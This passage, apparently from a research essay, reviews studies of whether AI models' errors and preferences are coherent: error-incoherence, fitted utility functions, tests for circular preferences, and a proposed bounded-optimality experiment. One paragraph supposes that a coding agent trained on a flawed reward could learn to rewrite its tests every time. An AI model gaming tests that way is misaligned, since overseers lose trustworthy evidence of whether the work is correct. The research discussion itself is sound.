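Ordinary improvement can therefore produce the pattern Hägele and colleagues found for scale. Suppose a small model is right 80 percent of the time on each of nine easy questions and always wrong on a tenth, perhaps because the answer key is mistaken. Its error-incoherence across the ten questions is 51 percent. For a large model that is right 99 percent of the time on the nine and still always wrong on the tenth, the figure is 8 percent. On each of ten hard questions, the small model might be right 20 percent of the time and the large one 50 percent, so error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent. The large model is simply more accurate on both sets. The paper's main multiple-choice results use a different measure of error, but the researchers report that the squared-error version behaves similarly.

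These invented numbers also reproduce the link between longer reasoning and incoherence, since the large model's error-incoherence is 8 percent on easy questions and 50 percent on hard ones, which usually take longer. Critics pointed out that this comparison confounds length of reasoning with difficulty. Comparing long and short responses to the same question removes most of the problem, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer in the runs where it is unsure. Critics also noted that for some questions, a long argument may be able to make several answers plausible, while a short argument can do so for only one or two. The scatter would then come from the questions and not from a weakness in the models.

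A more basic objection is that error-incoherence is different from incoherence in decision theory. The academic with circular preferences pays for the same three swaps every time, so her behavior has no variance and her error-incoherence is 0. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player is coherent in the decision-theoretic sense, yet its moves vary at random. The measure also does not depend on the size of the error. A system that almost never fails can have an error-incoherence close to 1, so a high value gives little reassurance about what the system does when it succeeds.

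Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" and made clear that the measure concerns only the proportions of bias and variance in a model's errors, not how often the model fails or how consistent it is when it succeeds. Their revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still consider these proportions important because unintended actions that differ from one run to the next are less likely to add up to steady pursuit of a bad goal, and the failures may look more like industrial accidents. They also replied that developers train models to make fewer errors, which does not directly target the proportions of bias and variance in the errors that remain.

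This is a reasonable defense of the measure, but the experiments provide little evidence about goals. Bias in the synthetic task came from the small networks' limited ability, since every network trained on the same correct objective. The other tasks also had well-defined targets, and Hägele and colleagues say they don't think the training objectives for these tasks were seriously wrong. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. For example, a coding agent that learns to rewrite the tests might do so every time.

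### Do models' choices fit a utility function?

Other researchers measure something closer to coherence in the decision-theory sense. They ask a model to choose between pairs of options and check whether the choices are consistent with one another. In these studies, a preference is a pattern of choices, which a model can have whether or not it feels anything.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If x and y are two outcomes, the fitted model predicts

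P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For example, if the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

Utilities fitted to the models' choices described larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose by tossing a coin. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, which is the value expected utility theory requires. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

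This is evidence that coherence increases with capability. The fitted utility function depends only on the outcomes, so the result isn't trivial even though, as Shah points out, every policy maximizes some utility function. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and 500 bell curves, one for each outcome, could easily fail to predict the preferences within those pairs.

In the most direct criticism, *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the choices extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. If a model chooses an outcome over some alternative, it should also choose a stronger version over that alternative. They compared all seven versions of each outcome with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, for 420,000 choices per model. A comparison passed if the model never chose a stronger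 version less often than a weaker one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning passed more often than the largest without it. The middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not rise steadily with size.

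The test is strict, because a single dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing one version is 50 percent and its chance of choosing the next stronger one is 60 percent. With 20 independent trials of each, there is about a 21 percent chance that the model would choose the stronger version less often than the weaker one. Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer, which reduces the effect of luck. In other comparisons the test is easy to pass, because the alternative is so attractive that the model always chooses it, and the seven rates are all zero. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret by themselves, but luck is unlikely to explain the large improvement with reasoning.

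### Newer tests of preferences

The models in both studies only had to state a preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models from 10 providers carry out the task they chose. Each model picked which question to answer in 900 pairs and which professional task to do in 720 pairs. It also chose between longer and shorter versions of the same job. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, and their preferences were stronger.

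These two trends are partly linked. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three options and follows it in each pairwise choice with probability p. The chance of a cycle is then p(1 − p), which is 21 percent when p is 0.7, 9 percent when p is 0.9 and about 1 percent when p is 0.99. Cycles can therefore become rarer just because a model follows the same ranking more reliably. More reliable choices still make the model more coherent and leave less for an exploiter to gain.

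Cycles can also arise from a mixture of rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may use different transitive rankings on different occasions. If a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. If it keeps one ranking throughout a conversation, nobody can exploit a cycle within that conversation, but someone who trades with many copies of the model still could.

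Models used as judges show no simple trend. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compared judgments of long answers to questions, GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, produced cycles in 4.7 percent of the testable cases, compared with 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

A model can also rank options consistently but assign them inconsistent values. Suppose it values an upgrade from hotel A to hotel B at $40, from B to C at $30, and from A directly to C at $100. Its ranking of the hotels is consistent, but no utility function measured in dollars fits all three numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. They found large and persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The judgments concerned what another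 person would want, so they test how well a model represents someone else's preferences more than whether its own are coherent. An assistant that shops for its user depends on representing the user's preferences well.

The models do better on framing. In one test from *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave consistent answers to differently worded versions of a question about 85 percent of the time, a model called Scout about 90 percent, and eight other models 100 percent. The order of the options still affected some models. When the researchers reversed the options in a question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing a particular answer fell by 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by less than one point for three of the models but by 10.6 points for Mistral's model. Scout also repeated its answers more consistently than people did, but it was more likely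 to agree with two opposite statements about its personality.

The order in which options are presented also complicates the earlier results. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between the outcomes. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found large order effects in several models and removed them before calculating the strength of preferences. Both methods make it easier to measure what a model prefers, but they partly hide an inconsistency that someone could exploit.

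Finally, a coherent set of choices may have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models could rank outcomes coherently without writing noticeably better when a preferred outcome was at stake. The 60 percent figure from *Utility Engineering* shows that the fitted utilities predict some open-ended answers. But naming a favorite painting is still a choice among outcomes, and requires much less of a model than working toward an outcome over a long task.

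### Reliability on easy questions

Another recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), measures whether models are consistently right. It includes 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants in a group.

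Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The questions were also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers built each group around a question that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Even so, the result counts against the idea that capable models no longer make mistakes people can see. It also shows why error-incoherence is a poor measure of progress. A model that was right 97 percent of the time on every question, and always gave the same wrong answer when it missed a given question, would have an error-incoherence of 97 percent.

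Of the remaining mistakes, 73 percent involved images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This could mean that the networks' visual processing discards information that later reasoning can't recover. If so, more time for each answer would not be enough, and a better program might need different weights or even a different design.

### An experiment that would test bounded optimality

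None of these studies tests bounded optimality, which would require checking whether a better program was feasible on the same machine. They measure how inconsistent a model is, but not whether removing the inconsistencies would make it more valuable. Comparing small models with large ones can't show whether either is boundedly optimal, since the large models run on different machines with different best programs. Many of the inconsistencies may also have no effect on the designer's goal. For example, a model with circular preferences about pets could still do its job well.

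The comparison by Ajayi and colleagues comes closest to testing bounded optimality, because reasoning improved consistency without a larger model. But they did not measure the value of that improvement or weigh it against the extra tokens the models used.

A direct test could use an open-weight model that buys flights for simulated customers. Each customer would have a known utility function, and the model's score would be the trip's value to the customer minus its price and a penalty for computation. In some sessions, a trader would try to exploit the model by describing the same flight in two ways or by offering a cycle of exchanges. In others, only a long calculation could reveal the inconsistency. Researchers would fix the number of weights, the memory and the computation per session, and try to build a more consistent program within those limits. They could train the weights further,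 add a short record of past trades, or distill a larger model into the same network.

As with the check for circular preferences, whether a repair was worth making would depend on how often exploiters appeared, so the researchers should vary this rate and repeat the test with models of several sizes. If incoherence remained only where every repair they tried lowered the score, that would support the prediction of lasting incoherence. If models became consistent even in sessions without exploiters and where consistency reduced their earnings, that would be evidence of a general pull toward coherence. If a repair that needed little computation raised the score, that would show that training had missed a better program, as the rule about trying every problem once did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

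A failed search for repairs would not prove that none existed, so the researchers would also need a problem small enough to solve exactly. They could use a controller with four memory states that receives one of three signals at each step and chooses between two actions. Its current state determines its action, and the state and signal together determine its next state. There are 4¹² × 2⁴ such controllers, or about 268 million, and a computer could test them all. The researchers could then train networks restricted to four internal states and count how many more contradictory choices they make than the best controller. Repeating the test with two and three states would show how many of the best controller's contradictions disappear as states are added.
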